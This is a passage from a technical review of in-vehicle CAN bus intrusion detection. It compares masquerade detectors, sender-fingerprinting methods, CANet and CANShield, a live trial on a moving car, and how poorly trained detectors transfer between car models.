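| Reversing lights, forced off | 100 | One bit | 0.913 |
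| Reversing lights, forced on | 100 | One bit | 0.888 |
| Coolant temperature | 10 | Large | 0.831 |

A masquerade is easiest to detect when the signal changes a lot and the message repeats often. The coolant attack changes its signal as drastically as the speedometer attack does, but when the windows were shortest, about 21 milliseconds, 78% of those during the attack contained no message from the targeted identifier, so no detector could have found a forgery in them. Lengthening the windows to 178 milliseconds solves this but slows the response.

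The score of 0.831 also makes the detector look better than it is, because only about 5% of the coolant windows were attacks. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.218, against 0.054 for guessing. A car that acted on these alerts would mostly be responding to false alarms.

Ameen and colleagues compare their detector with a 2025 method by Marfo and colleagues, which scored between 0.24 and 0.97 on windows of the same size. Its scores rose to between 0.86 and 0.99 on windows of 2 to 15 seconds, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 60 to 450 metres in that time. Ameen and colleagues also cite a 2025 detector by Jiang and colleagues that learned without labelled attacks and reached 0.75 on ROAD.

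The 2026 detector trained on the first 70% of each attack recording and was tested on the rest, so it had already seen part of every attack, an advantage that a detector in a real car would not have. Ameen and colleagues say that their results don't establish how it would perform on other attacks or vehicles. They also warn that most ROAD masquerade attacks set a signal to an extreme value, and that an attacker who chose plausible values would be harder to detect.

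### Recognising the sender

Another approach is to identify which control unit sent a message. The signal on the wire carries small traces of the hardware that produced it. A detector can learn each unit's traces and raise an alert when an identifier that belongs to one unit arrives with the traces of another. This would catch a masquerade even if the forged value were plausible, and it would also identify the unit to isolate.

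Every control unit times its messages with its own clock, and no two clocks run at quite the same speed. If one runs 50 parts per million fast, a message due every 10 milliseconds goes out half a microsecond early each time. That is too little to notice, but the error adds up to 3 milliseconds every minute. Another unit's clock may lose 1 millisecond a minute. A detector can track the accumulated error for each identifier, which changes at a steady rate until a different unit starts sending that identifier. Cho and Shin's 2016 detector works this way. It needs messages that repeat regularly, and Serag and colleagues note that accurate, continuous tracking is a heavy load for an ordinary control unit. A sender that controls its timing carefully enough can also imitate another unit's rate.

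CAN represents bits as a voltage difference between two wires. Because of small manufacturing differences, each control unit's voltage reaches slightly different levels and rises and falls at a slightly different speed. A detector with a voltage sampler can compare each message's voltage with the stored profile of the identifier's rightful sender.

These profiles drift with temperature and other environmental conditions. Suppose unit A normally produces 2.00 volts and unit B 2.04, and the detector accepts anything within 0.02 volts of the expected value. If A drifts to 2.03 as the car warms up, its genuine messages trigger alerts. Widening the tolerance to 0.04 volts stops the alerts, but the detector then also accepts messages that B forges in A's name.

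The usual remedy is to keep updating the profiles with fresh measurements. An intruder who can influence these updates may gradually corrupt a profile, so Serag and colleagues stress that the updates need protection. Even so, they judge that research on physical traces has produced detectors with few false alarms, some reliable enough to pair with a device that destroys a forged message before other units accept it.

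**Signal delay.** A signal needs about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of cable. If a detector has connections to both ends of the bus, it can compare when a message reaches each end and calculate where it came from. For a bus of length L and a signal speed v, a message that reaches end A later than end B by a time Δ started at a distance from A of

x = (L + vΔ) / 2

On a 10-metre bus with a signal speed of 0.2 metres per nanosecond, a message that reaches A 20 nanoseconds before it reaches B has Δ = −20, so its sender is 3 metres from A. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the estimated position by 10 centimetres, which is about the accuracy that Serag and colleagues report for the best of these methods. Location is hard to fake, and they consider the approach effective even against an intruder with physical access, but it has the drawback of requiring extra wiring.

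A method presented in August 2025 tries to do without that wiring. In the work-in-progress paper *Intrusion Detection and Localization for CAN by Extracting Propagation Delay Features from Message Intervals*, Tang, Serag and colleagues (2025) measure the natural pauses between consecutive messages and find that they depend strongly on the distances between units. This makes physical sense, since a distant unit learns later that the bus is free, and its message then takes longer to reach the detector. The method needs no change to the control units' software or traffic. The researchers refined their theory with experiments and used it to propose ways of detecting and locating an impersonator.

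ROAD can't be used to test any of these methods, and Verma and colleagues say that it isn't useful for detectors that work on the physical signal. The recordings contain identifiers, data and arrival times, but no voltages. The arrival times are accurate only to 100 microseconds. A signal can travel 20 kilometres in that time, so delays along a few metres of cable can't be measured from them.

Clock drift should be visible at that resolution, but the way the researchers made the masquerades keeps it from revealing the attack. The genuine unit was still transmitting during the attack, each forged message followed one of its messages, and the researchers deleted the genuine messages afterwards. The forged messages therefore kept time with the genuine unit's clock, whereas in a real masquerade they would normally follow the clock of the unit that sent them. A clock detector would measure the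 expected slope and classify the recording as normal.

A fair test would need voltage and timing measurements from a car in which someone had silenced a control unit. Verma and colleagues list real masquerades and physical-level measurements among the gaps remaining after ROAD. Until researchers record both together, they have to test sender identification on their own private measurements, which other groups cannot easily check or compare.

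## CANShield and detectors that predict normal traffic

A masquerade attack leaves the timing of messages almost unchanged, and few researchers can measure the physical traces that identify a sender. The values inside the messages are easier to record, and they are related to one another. On a straight road, for example, the four wheels turn at nearly the same speed, and the dashboard speed should agree with them. A detector that has learned these relationships from normal driving can estimate what each signal should be and raise an alert when the value on the bus is very different.

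Detectors that predict normal traffic can be trained without examples of attacks. Taylor (2017), in *Anomaly-based detection of malicious activity in in-vehicle networks*, argued that this suits cars because machines generate the traffic, which makes it more predictable than traffic on other networks. Taylor also argued that attackers have to tailor their attacks to each car model, so a list of known attacks would soon be out of date. The approach assumes that attacks look different from all other anomalies in the traffic, which Taylor acknowledged is hard to confirm.

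*A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to produce the estimate. A prediction method estimates the next value from past ones. A reconstruction method compresses recent traffic into a few numbers, rebuilds the traffic from them and compares the copy with the original. Both can catch values that are suspicious only in context. For example, two successive speed readings may each be possible, but the jump between them would need more acceleration than the car can produce.

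### Forecasting an attack

These detectors predict normal traffic and then evaluate each message after it arrives. They do not forecast attacks, which would require raising an alert before the first forged message.

In *Look-Ahead Cyber-Threat Forecasting for Connected and Automated Transport*, Amin, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) claim to forecast threats. They trained a neural network on a series of traffic snapshots, each recording which identifiers were active together and how regularly they appeared. Forecasting one second ahead, the network reached an F1 of 0.94 on the Car-Hacking dataset and did slightly worse on OTIDS, an older set of recordings.

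A forecast of this kind can score well by always predicting that the next second will be like the present one. In the Car-Hacking recordings, a new burst of injection starts every six to eight seconds and lasts three to five. In a four-second burst, this rule gets three of the four attack seconds right and raises one false alarm when the burst ends, so its precision, detection rate and F1 are all 0.75. The difference between 0.75 and 0.94 may come from the regular timing of the bursts, which a real attacker has no reason to keep.

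An intruder who probes the network beforehand might leave traces that a model could learn, but there are no such traces on the bus if the intruder hasn't sent anything yet. The result therefore doesn't establish that anyone can forecast a real attack. Amin and colleagues call the task underexplored.

### From the next message to the whole network

In 2016, Adrian Taylor, Sylvain Leblanc and Nathalie Japkowicz published a next-message predictor that used recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Each identifier had its own network, which read the bits of each message and predicted the bits of the next one. The anomaly score was the difference between the predicted and actual messages. Taylor's thesis a year later, based on traffic from a 2012 Subaru Impreza, also aimed to detect attacks without knowing what the messages mean.

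Other researchers decoded the messages first. *Towards a CAN IDS based on a neural-network data field predictor* (2018) describes how they obtained the signals from a carmaker or by reverse engineering, trained a network to predict the next values, and used the prediction error to detect anomalies. The paper then tries to avoid decoding by predicting all 64 bits of the data field directly.

When each identifier has its own model, no model can detect a disagreement between signals in messages with different identifiers, such as wheel speed and vehicle speed. An attacker who replays genuine values from an earlier drive gives each model a plausible sequence. After the first few messages, forged values also fill the model's memory, so its predictions start to follow them.

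Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019), in *CANet*, tackled this at Bosch and its subsidiary ETAS. CANet still gives each identifier its own recurrent network, but it joins their memories into one long list of numbers that represents the state of the whole car. Whenever a message arrives, its network updates its part of the list. Further layers then try to reconstruct the current signals of every identifier from the full list. The error for a message is the sum of the squared differences between its signals s and their reconstructions ŝ:

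error = Σ (ŝ − s)²

CANet raises an alert if any signal's latest error exceeds that signal's threshold. Each threshold is set so that only one normal value in 10,000 exceeds it.

The team tested CANet on a real test vehicle and on synthetic traffic, which they published as the SynCAN dataset. Both tests used 20 signals. The table gives the share of attack messages that CANet and the 2016 predictor caught.

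| Attack | What happens to the signal | CANet, synthetic | Predictor, synthetic | CANet, real car | Predictor, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Jumps to a constant value or freezes | 95.5% | 33.0% | 91.3% | 26.9% |
| Continuous change | Drifts slowly from its true value | 76.5% | 1.5% | 70.1% | 57.7% |
| Playback | Repeats values from another time | 90.5% | 2.0% | 87.8% | 13.4% |
| Suppress | Stops arriving | 61.3% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
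| Flooding | Arrives far too often | 90.1% | 64.4% | 80.2% | 18.2% |

The benefit of the joint memory is clearest for playback attacks, because a detector can catch them only when they contradict other signals. The comparison somewhat favours CANet. Hanselmann and colleagues picked real signals that each had at least one related signal among the 20, and they rebuilt the 2016 predictor themselves to read signals instead of bits. The test on real data also had only about ten attacks of each type, each lasting a few seconds.

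CANet is bad at detecting attacks that stop messages from arriving, because it has no access to the time. A timing rule catches these attacks easily, so the two kinds of detector complement each other.

Raising an alert whenever any signal exceeds its threshold causes more false alarms as signals are added. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 signals is over its threshold at a given moment would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or 0.2%. The false positive rates on normal traffic were higher, at 1.0% for the synthetic data and 0.6% for the real car. For the 688 signals from a 2017 Hyundai Sonata in the *X-CANIDS Dataset* (Jeong, 2024), the same calculation gives almost 7%.

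### CANShield, step by step

*CANShield* (Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) still models all the signals together, but replaces the recurrent networks with a method from image processing.

CANShield first decodes the messages into signals, using either the carmaker's definitions or a reverse-engineering tool. A defender picks the most important signals to monitor, and CANShield adds others that correlate strongly with them. It then sorts the signals so that related ones are next to each other.

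The sorted signals become the rows of a grid, and each new message adds a column. A message updates only the signals it carries, so the other rows repeat their last known value, since most of the grid would otherwise be empty.

A short grid shows fast changes in detail but misses slow ones, while a long grid would need a larger neural network. CANShield therefore builds three grids of 50 columns from the same traffic. The first uses every message, the second every fifth and the third every tenth, so they cover the last 50, 250 and 500 messages.

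Each grid goes to its own autoencoder, a neural network that has to squeeze its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuild it on the other side. The narrow layer can't store every value, so in training on normal driving the network learns the regularities that let it rebuild normal traffic from little information. It rebuilds combinations that it has never seen poorly. The error for signal i in column j is the absolute difference between the observed value x and the rebuilt value x̂:

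L(i, j) = |x(i, j) − x̂(i, j)|

An average of all these errors would hide a fault in one signal among twenty. CANShield applies three thresholds instead, all derived from normal traffic:

1. An error counts as a violation if it is larger than 95% of that signal's normal errors.
2. CANShield flags a signal if it has more violations across the 50 columns than it has in 99% of normal grids.
3. The grid's score P is the share of signals flagged, and CANShield raises an alert if the average of the three grids' scores exceeds a final limit.

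The average is simply (P₁ + P₂ + P₃) / 3.

Suppose CANShield watches four signals in a car driving steadily at 50 km/h (all numbers in this example are invented). An intruder silences the unit that reports vehicle speed and sends 90 km/h in its place. CANShield scales every signal to between 0 and 1, and for speed, 1 stands for 200 km/h.

| Signal | Observed | Rebuilt | Error | Largest normal error |
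|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (50 km/h) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Vehicle speed (forged, 90 km/h) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Steering angle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Coolant temperature | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Neither speed is unusual alone, but the two always agreed in training. The autoencoder therefore rebuilds them as 58 and 62 km/h, and both errors are too large, so the detector flags the genuine wheel speed along with the forged vehicle speed. CANet's errors also rise in untouched signals that are related to the forged one. Such an alert narrows the fault to a group of signals but does not identify the false one, which makes it harder to isolate the right control unit.

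Suppose CANShield allows five violations per signal in each grid and has a final limit of 0.2. If two of four signals are flagged, the grid's score is 0.5.

| Messages since the forgery began | Forged columns in the three grids | Scores of the three grids | Average | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 4, 2 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 | No |
| 40 | 40, 8, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 60 | 50, 12, 6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |

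The first grid alone would have flagged both signals after six messages. Averaging delays the alert until about the thirtieth message, but it also keeps a brief disturbance in only one grid from setting off an alarm. Shahriar and colleagues report the same trade-off in their tests.

### What CANShield achieved in 2022

The CANShield paper tests the detector on SynCAN and on the masquerades in the ROAD recordings. For SynCAN, it reports detection rates at a false positive rate of about 1% and the area under the ROC curve, a ranking score where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column below is for a single autoencoder that averages its errors, without the three thresholds or the extra grids.

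| Attack on SynCAN | CANShield, area | CANet, area | CANShield, detection rate | CANet, detection rate | Single autoencoder, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0.997 | 0.979 | 98.8% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| Suppress | 0.985 | 0.882 | 78.1% | 61.3% | 33.8% |
| Plateau | 0.961 | 0.983 | 48.6% | 95.5% | 53.4% |
| Continuous change | 0.870 | 0.936 | 42.7% | 76.5% | 46.3% |
| Playback | 0.948 | 0.974 | 68.9% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

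CANShield and CANet perform almost equally on average, with areas under the curve of 0.952 and 0.951. CANShield is better at detecting the two attacks that a timing rule would also catch, and CANet is better at detecting all three kinds of masquerade. The detection rates overstate the gap because CANet's appear to come from its own paper, which scored single messages, while CANShield scored whole grids. CANet also had a higher false positive rate on the plateau attack, at 2.5%.

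At the low false positive rate a car needs, CANShield's three thresholds and multiple grids did not improve detection of masquerades, the attacks it was meant to catch. At a rate of about 1%, the single autoencoder caught a slightly larger share of every masquerade than the full system did. The additions did improve the areas under the curve, and they greatly improved the results on flooding and suppression.

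CANShield took up to a couple of seconds to detect some of the SynCAN attacks, and a car at 30 metres per second travels about 60 metres in two seconds. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the SynCAN attacks exist only in edited data, so some forged values may be too close to the true ones to do harm. Some of the misses and delays would then matter less.

On ROAD the area was about 1.00 for every attack, and detection was almost instant. Two choices made this easier. CANShield could not track the hundreds of signals in the recordings, so the team chose the seven that the attacks had compromised and added two correlated signals for each. A carmaker would have to choose signals without knowing the attack. The team also searched widely for the best threshold settings. The forged values are mostly extreme, like those in the crudest plateau attacks.

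### Comparing signals with each other

A detector can also check relations between signals without estimating their values. According to *Towards a CAN IDS based on a neural-network data field predictor*, Ganesan and colleagues did this in 2017 by learning how pairs of signals, such as speed and accelerator pedal position, normally vary together.

Moriano, Bridges and Iannacone (2022), in *Detecting CAN Masquerade Attacks with Signal Clustering Similarity*, extended the idea from pairs of signals to all the signals at once. They clustered signals that behave alike over time. Wheel speed and vehicle speed would normally share a cluster, but a forged vehicle speed would fall outside it. They then measured how similar the clusters from one recording are to those from another. On ROAD, this similarity differed significantly between attack and normal recordings when they chose suitable clustering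 settings.

This forensic method examines a recording afterwards. It can help establish that an attack took place, which the Jeep's owners had no way to do. The team left real-time detection in a moving car for future work.

### Masquerade detectors in 2026

MIDS (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent detector designed to catch masquerades. It processes message identifiers and data in two parallel streams, then combines them. Both streams use Mamba, a type of sequence network that carries a compact running summary forward instead of comparing every message with every other one. MIDS reads each window of traffic forwards and backwards, so it can judge a message by what came after it as well as before.

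The team recorded over 100 million messages from a Tesla Model 3 in three driving regimes and altered the recordings to create 54 variants of masquerade attack. They replaced messages in their original time slots to preserve the traffic's timing. MIDS reached an F1 of 96.94%, more than eight percentage points above the best detector the team could reproduce, and took 1.147 milliseconds per window. On four public datasets, including ROAD, its F1 ranged from 93.70% to 99.61%.

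The Tesla's traffic is real but the attacks on it are simulated, so no control unit responded to the forged values and the rest of the traffic was unaffected. In a real attack, some of the other signals would change too, which might make the forgery easier or harder to detect. Some of the 54 variants change only a message's identifier, and these are an easier test than the variants that change only the data. Changing the identifier leaves one identifier with a message too few and another with one too many, so a detector can catch it by counting messages, without modeling the signals.

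The graph-based detector by Ameen and colleagues, which learns from labelled attacks, did worst on ROAD when the forged message was rare. A predictor trained on normal driving faces the same difficulty, because it has little to compare when a signal rarely appears.

### Limits of learning what is normal

*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* notes that carmakers keep the definitions of their signals private. A carmaker can still decode its own traffic, and Shahriar and colleagues assume that CANShield will be installed by the carmaker or by someone with a good reverse-engineering tool. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a detector's results. Hanselmann and colleagues released synthetic data because carmakers usually regard real traffic and its definitions as their intellectual property, and the first public version of ROAD had no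 decoded signals.

This problem has partial workarounds. Jeong's 688 signals come from an openly available database of Hyundai definitions, and models that predict raw bits don't need definitions. Raw bits reflect the size of a change less accurately, though. When a speed rises from 127 to 128, it changes by one unit, but every bit in an eight-bit field flips.

A harder problem is that unusual driving can be genuine. Suppose the car in the CANShield example pulls away on ice. The driven wheels spin at 90 km/h while the car moves at 50 km/h, so the two speeds disagree just as they did in the forgery. The detector raises an alert just when the driver or the driving software needs the stability control to work undisturbed. More training data helps, and Shahriar and colleagues assume that it covers a wide range of drivers and driving situations, but emergencies are rare. The CANet paper simplified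 the problem by leaving out even routine events such as starting and stopping the engine.

CANet correctly classifies about 99% of normal traffic, but Hanselmann and colleagues wrote that use in a vehicle requires 100%, because a false alarm might lead the car to advise the driver to stop or see a mechanic. A model fitted to one car may also raise many more false alarms in another.

Checks between signals work only if an intruder leaves some of the signals alone. If every related value changes consistently, the forged traffic describes a drive that could have happened, and a model of normal driving has nothing abnormal to detect. The 2026 detector by Ameen and colleagues relies on the explicit assumption that an attacker doesn't control all the control units at once and can't perfectly reproduce the relations between signals. This is reasonable for an intruder who has taken over one or two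 units. Comparisons are also more useful when the signals come from independent sensors, since two values computed from the same sensor will agree even when its reading is false.

Steering commands are harder to check than measurements such as wheel speed. A model can learn that the steering angle should follow the command, but the two will still agree if the steering unit obeys a forged command. To detect the forgery, the model would need evidence that the road didn't require a turn. The false-value attacks in ROAD target speeds, a temperature and lights, so CANShield's near-perfect scores on them don't show how well it would detect a forged steering command.

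Finally, the models have to run on a car's own computers. CANShield needs 525 kilobytes of memory, far less than CANet's 8,718. Each check took about 1 millisecond on a laptop and 10 on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer that is still more powerful than many control units. Only the laptop met the team's target of under 2 milliseconds. The ROAD car's bus carries roughly 2,200 messages a second, so about 22 arrive during each 10-millisecond check, and the Raspberry Pi could not run a check after every one. The graph-based detector needed between 2.3 and 5.9 milliseconds per window on an Apple M4, a current desktop and laptop chip, not counting the time to decode the signals.

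## The CAN-MIRGU trial and the transfer of detectors between cars

Almost every detector described so far was tested on recorded attacks, usually from a parked car, a car on rollers or traffic that researchers had edited. A team from Robert Gordon University in Scotland and the engineering company Horiba MIRA instead sent forged messages in a car while someone was driving it, and later ran two detectors inside the same car.

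### Attacks on a moving car

*CAN-MIRGU* (Rajapaksha, Madzudzo and colleagues, 2024) describes the recordings, which come from a fully electric 2016 car of an unnamed make. The car can drive itself, but the team switched that mode off for safety. Trained drivers drove it on public roads in the UK over six weeks, as an average motorist would. For the attacks, they moved to Horiba MIRA's proving ground and drove at 30 mph or less.

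| Part of the dataset | Attacks | Duration | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | None | 17 h 8 min | Drove on public roads |
| Injection | 26 | 2 h 9 min | Forged messages in the moving car |
| Suspension | 5 | 26 min | Deleted one sender's messages from normal recordings |
| Masquerade | 5 | 19 min | Deleted the genuine messages from injection recordings |

ROAD has three hours of normal traffic and Car-Hacking has about eight minutes. The CAN-MIRGU attacks also cover more of the car, targeting 13 of its 56 identifiers, from the most frequent to the rarest.

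The team calls the injection attacks physically verified, meaning they watched how the car responded. Flooding the bus and replaying old steering and engine messages had no visible effect. The flooding may have failed because the messages didn't pass a check that this car applies. Most of the other attacks set off warning lights and sounds. Two attacks on the gear control were more serious. One made the steering wheel so stiff that the driver had to use considerable force, and the other made it so loose that the car overreacted to small movements.

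False wheel speeds made the speedometer read 159 mph while the car was travelling at 30 mph, but the car still drove normally. A similar attack had immobilised the ROAD car, so the same kind of forgery can affect different cars very differently. Forging the steering angle produced only warnings. Rajapaksha and colleagues think the gear attacks could push a car out of its lane if it were driving itself, but they did not test this.

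### Two detectors on a small computer

Rajapaksha (2024), in *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks*, a doctoral thesis, describes the detectors that went into this car. Both learn from normal traffic alone.

The first detector uses only message identifiers. A recurrent network predicts each identifier from those just before and just after it, and the detector flags a message as an anomaly if the network gave its identifier a very low probability. Five earlier messages were enough to predict the frequent identifiers, but the rare ones needed thirty, so Rajapaksha trained three networks, each for a different group of identifiers.

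The second detector uses message content. It has one autoencoder per identifier, which takes as input the message's own bytes and the bytes elsewhere on the bus that usually vary with them. Each autoencoder contains a smaller one, because an ordinary autoencoder tended to reconstruct abnormal values too well. The detector works on raw bytes, so the signals don't need to be decoded first.

Both detectors ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 connected to the car's gateway like another control unit. The car sends about 2,000 messages a second, or one every 0.5 milliseconds, but the first versions of the two detectors, running together, needed 0.56 milliseconds per message. At that rate, a minute of traffic takes 67 seconds to process, which leaves the detectors seven seconds behind. Smaller networks cut the time to 0.44 milliseconds per message, and the Raspberry Pi kept up using 78% of its processor.

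A car with more identifiers would need more computing, and Rajapaksha suggests a second Raspberry Pi for such cars.

### What the trial measured

The thesis's abstract reports over 99% detection for 23 attacks, with a delay of 25 milliseconds. Both figures need some unpacking.

The 25 milliseconds is the length of the window that the detectors classify, which holds about 50 messages. It is not a measured delay between the first forged message and the alert. During the live trial, Rajapaksha saw alerts appear promptly once an attack started.

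The detection rates come from running the same models on the CAN-MIRGU recordings on a laptop. Rajapaksha explains that a percentage couldn't be calculated from watching live alerts. The table shows a few of the results, with the false positive rate in brackets. The timing rule is an older detector of Rajapaksha's, included for comparison.

| Attack | Timing rule | Identifier detector | Content detector |
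|---|---|---|---|
| Power steering, injected | 100% (2.0%) | 94.2% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Parking brake, injected | 100% (9.0%) | 100% (0.0%) | 91.4% (0.0%) |
| Wiper warning, injected | 34.2% (6.5%) | 86.2% (5.2%) | 92.6% (3.8%) |
| Steering angle, masquerade | 0.9% (11.2%) | 71.1% (0.4%) | 99.9% (0.1%) |
| Brake warning, masquerade | 13.2% (8.5%) | 100% (2.1%) | 99.9% (0.1%) |
| Rarest message, suspension | 100% (10.8%) | 86.2% (2.7%) | 100% (0.7%) |

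The better of the two new detectors for each attack had a detection rate above 99% on 27 of the thesis's 29 attacks and an F1 above 99% on 23, so the abstract's figure probably refers to F1. Choosing the better detector for each attack afterwards is generous, because nobody knows in advance which attack a car will face. The car would have to use both detectors and would get the false alarms of both.

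Those false alarms are the weaker part of the result. There are 2,400 windows of 25 milliseconds in a minute, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces two or three false alerts a minute. On the injected steering angle attack, the content detector's rate was 1.1%, or about 26 false alerts a minute. These rates come from the attack recordings, and the thesis gives no count of alerts during a long normal drive.

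The masquerade scores have the same weakness as those on ROAD. The identifier detector caught every window of the brake masquerade, but it may have detected traces of the editing. The content detector's 99.9% is more convincing because the forged bytes were inconsistent with the rest of the traffic.

### What live running added, and what one car leaves open

Replaying a recording at the speed of the bus is enough to show whether a detector keeps up, and Rajapaksha found the 0.56-millisecond problem this way before connecting anything to the car. The live trial added evidence that the whole system works with real electronics and raises alerts while a moving car is under attack. The injection attacks also had effects that someone editing attacks into a recording would have to make up. In one, the car switched repeatedly between driving modes and jerked until the bus's error handling shut out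 the device sending the forged messages.

Rajapaksha gives no duration for the trial but describes the time in the car as limited. Much of the later training therefore used replayed recordings instead of live driving. The trial involved one car, driven at low speed on a closed site.

The self-driving mode stayed off throughout, which matters for the argument that detection must come before automation. When a car steers itself, its computers probably send commands that are absent or constant when a person drives. A detector trained only on human driving might mistake these commands for an attack. No one has shown with this car, either, that a detector can pick out a forged steering command from a stream of genuine ones.

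Even a longer trial would have left a carmaker with the question of whether the same detector would work in its other models.

### Why each model has its own traffic

CAN standardises how messages are sent, but each carmaker decides what they mean. Lampe and Meng (2023) note in *can-train-and-test* that manufacturers assign different identifiers to different control units and encode different data in the messages. According to Rajapaksha and colleagues, the specifications also vary by model, year and even trim. A more expensive trim may have extra control units, whose messages change the order and timing of the other messages on the bus. The CAN-MIRGU car uses 56 identifiers and the ROAD car uses 106.

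The timing rule from the ROAD benchmark shows what can happen when using a detector in a different car. The rule raises an alert when six messages with the same identifier arrive within 3.5 times the usual interval. Suppose an identifier belongs to the door unit in car A and repeats every 100 milliseconds, while in car B the same identifier carries wheel speed every 10 milliseconds.

| Trained on | Alert threshold | Used in | Span of six messages | Result |
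|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 350 ms | Car B, normal traffic | 50 ms | Constant alarm |
| Car B | 35 ms | Car A, normal traffic | 500 ms | No alert |
| Car B | 35 ms | Car A, one forged message for each genuine one | About 250 ms | No alert |

So a detector moved from one car to another can raise false alerts or miss attacks, depending on the direction of the transfer. Missed attacks are harder to notice, because a detector that never raises an alert looks the same as a working detector when there are no attacks.

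Detectors based on message content are also hard to transfer between cars, because a byte that holds a slowly changing temperature in one car may hold a counter in another. Koltai and colleagues cite an earlier survey's suggestion that detectors based on identifiers might transfer better, since the timing and order of messages could be similar between cars even when the content is not.

### Moving a trained detector to another car

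Hegde and colleagues tested this in their August 2026 preprint. Their detector compares each message's behaviour with the normal average for its identifier. They trained it on one dataset and ran it on another without retraining, using Car-Hacking, ROAD, GEM-CAN and a set of recordings from three cars. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, but in every move from one dataset to another the detector flagged all of the new car's normal traffic, a false positive rate of 100%.

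The detector transferred less badly between cars that shared many identifiers. The Hyundai Sonata and the Kia Soul, whose brands belong to the same corporate group, have 22 in common. When transferred between these two cars, the detector caught 94% to 98% of the attack windows but wrongly flagged 25% to 47% of the normal ones. The Chevrolet Spark shares only two or three identifiers with the other cars, and the false positive rate for transfers involving it returned to 100%, probably because the detector can use only its overall average for identifiers it does not know.

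Recalibrating on the new car brought F1 back to between 0.66 and 0.88 on every dataset except GEM-CAN, where it reached only 0.15. Hegde and colleagues also built a model that ignores identifiers, hoping it would transfer better. It averaged an F1 of 0.144 over 30 transfers between datasets, and they describe it as too weak to be useful. It was already a poor detector on the car it was trained on, with an F1 of only 0.48.

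*Relational Modelling for Automotive Cybersecurity* (Khreasat and Villarrubia González, 2026) trained detectors on Car-Hacking and tested them on ROAD, with partial success. The best features describe which identifier tends to follow which. Detectors using them caught ROAD's false wheel speeds moderately well, scoring 0.81 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, but failed on the false speedometer value and on fuzzing. Calibrating with 10% of the ROAD car's normal traffic closed the gap for the wheel speeds. It did not help with the speedometer attack, because the order of identifiers does not reveal that attack on any car.

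*FedLiTeCAN* (2025) reports much better figures for a small detector trained by federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their recordings: 98.5% accuracy across several datasets and 99.996% against attacks absent from its training. Training on several cars' data is a sensible response to the problem, but it is not the same as using the detector on a car that contributed no data. Accuracy also overstates how well a detector works when attacks are rare.

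### Retraining the same method for seven datasets

Even if detectors are trained separately for each car, a carmaker would like to use one method throughout its range. Koltai and colleagues tested whether the same choice of method suits different cars. In their June 2026 framework, they trained five detectors from scratch on each dataset's normal traffic, so the detectors had already seen each car's identifiers. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the three detectors that work on raw messages, where 50% is equivalent to chance.

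| Car | Relations between message values | Order of identifiers | Message frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia Soul | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Opel Astra | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Renault Clio | 90% | 71% | 87% |
| Hyundai Sonata (Car-Hacking) | 99% | 83% | 98% |
| Volvo V40 | 68% | 100% | 57% |
| ROAD car | 58% | 56% | 96% |
| CrySyS car | 97% | 98% | 95% |

Each detector did well on the data its inventors had used, and the ranking changed from car to car. The detector that uses the order of identifiers was almost perfect on the Volvo and barely better than chance on the ROAD car. The frequency detector did the reverse, but its F1 on the Volvo was still 98%, so a high F1 can be misleading when a detector is barely better than chance.

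The Astra and the Clio give the most informative comparison because their recordings contain identical attacks. The detector that looks for relations between values scored an F1 of 30% on the Astra and 89% on the Clio, so the difference must come mainly from the two cars' normal traffic. The attacks were made by editing the recordings and adjusting timestamps, which makes the comparison clean but not very realistic.

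The other two detectors, modelled on CANet and CANShield, need decoded signals, so Koltai and colleagues ran them on three datasets. Both did well on the synthetic SynCAN data, with F1 scores of 88% and 86%. Their scores fell to 16% and 66% on ROAD, and to 31% and 27% on the CrySyS car. The CANShield paper had reported near-perfect results on ROAD, but with signals chosen to suit the attacks and a wide search for the best thresholds. Koltai and colleagues mostly kept the default settings, although a limited search for better settings on ROAD and CrySyS changed little. They consider this fair because a carmaker could adjust a list of identifiers for each car model but would struggle to tune a detector extensively by hand every time.

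### Known and unknown cars

Both studies had to combine datasets that different laboratories had recorded in different ways, so a drop in performance might come from the recording method as much as from the car. Lampe and Meng avoided this by running the same nine kinds of attack on four cars, often on the road. The data's download page, *can-train-and-test* (Kidmose, 2023), lists the cars as a 2011 Chevrolet Impala, a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse, a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado and a 2017 Subaru Forester.

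The dataset comes in four sets, each with one training part and four tests, one for each combination of known or unknown car and known or unknown attacks. In the first set, the known car is the Impala and the unknown one is the Silverado. Lampe and Meng ran 18 machine learning models on it, one of which did not finish. The average F1 was 0.50 when both the car and the attacks were known, 0.42 when only the car was unknown, 0.46 when only the attacks were unknown, and 0.45 when both were unknown. They concluded that an unfamiliar car might disrupt a detector more than an unfamiliar attack.

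Those averages are hard to interpret, because some of the best scores belong to a model that apparently detects nothing. On the unknown car with known attacks, a clustering method had the highest F1, 0.962, with an accuracy of 0.9745 and a precision of 0.9497. The precision is the square of the accuracy, which is what a model gets if it calls every message normal. If normal messages make up a share p of the data, such a model's accuracy is p. Its precision, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, is

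p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²

and 0.9745² = 0.9497. The same relation holds for this method in all four tests of the set.

Other models' scores seem to count only the attack messages, which makes them more informative. The table gives the F1 of four of them.

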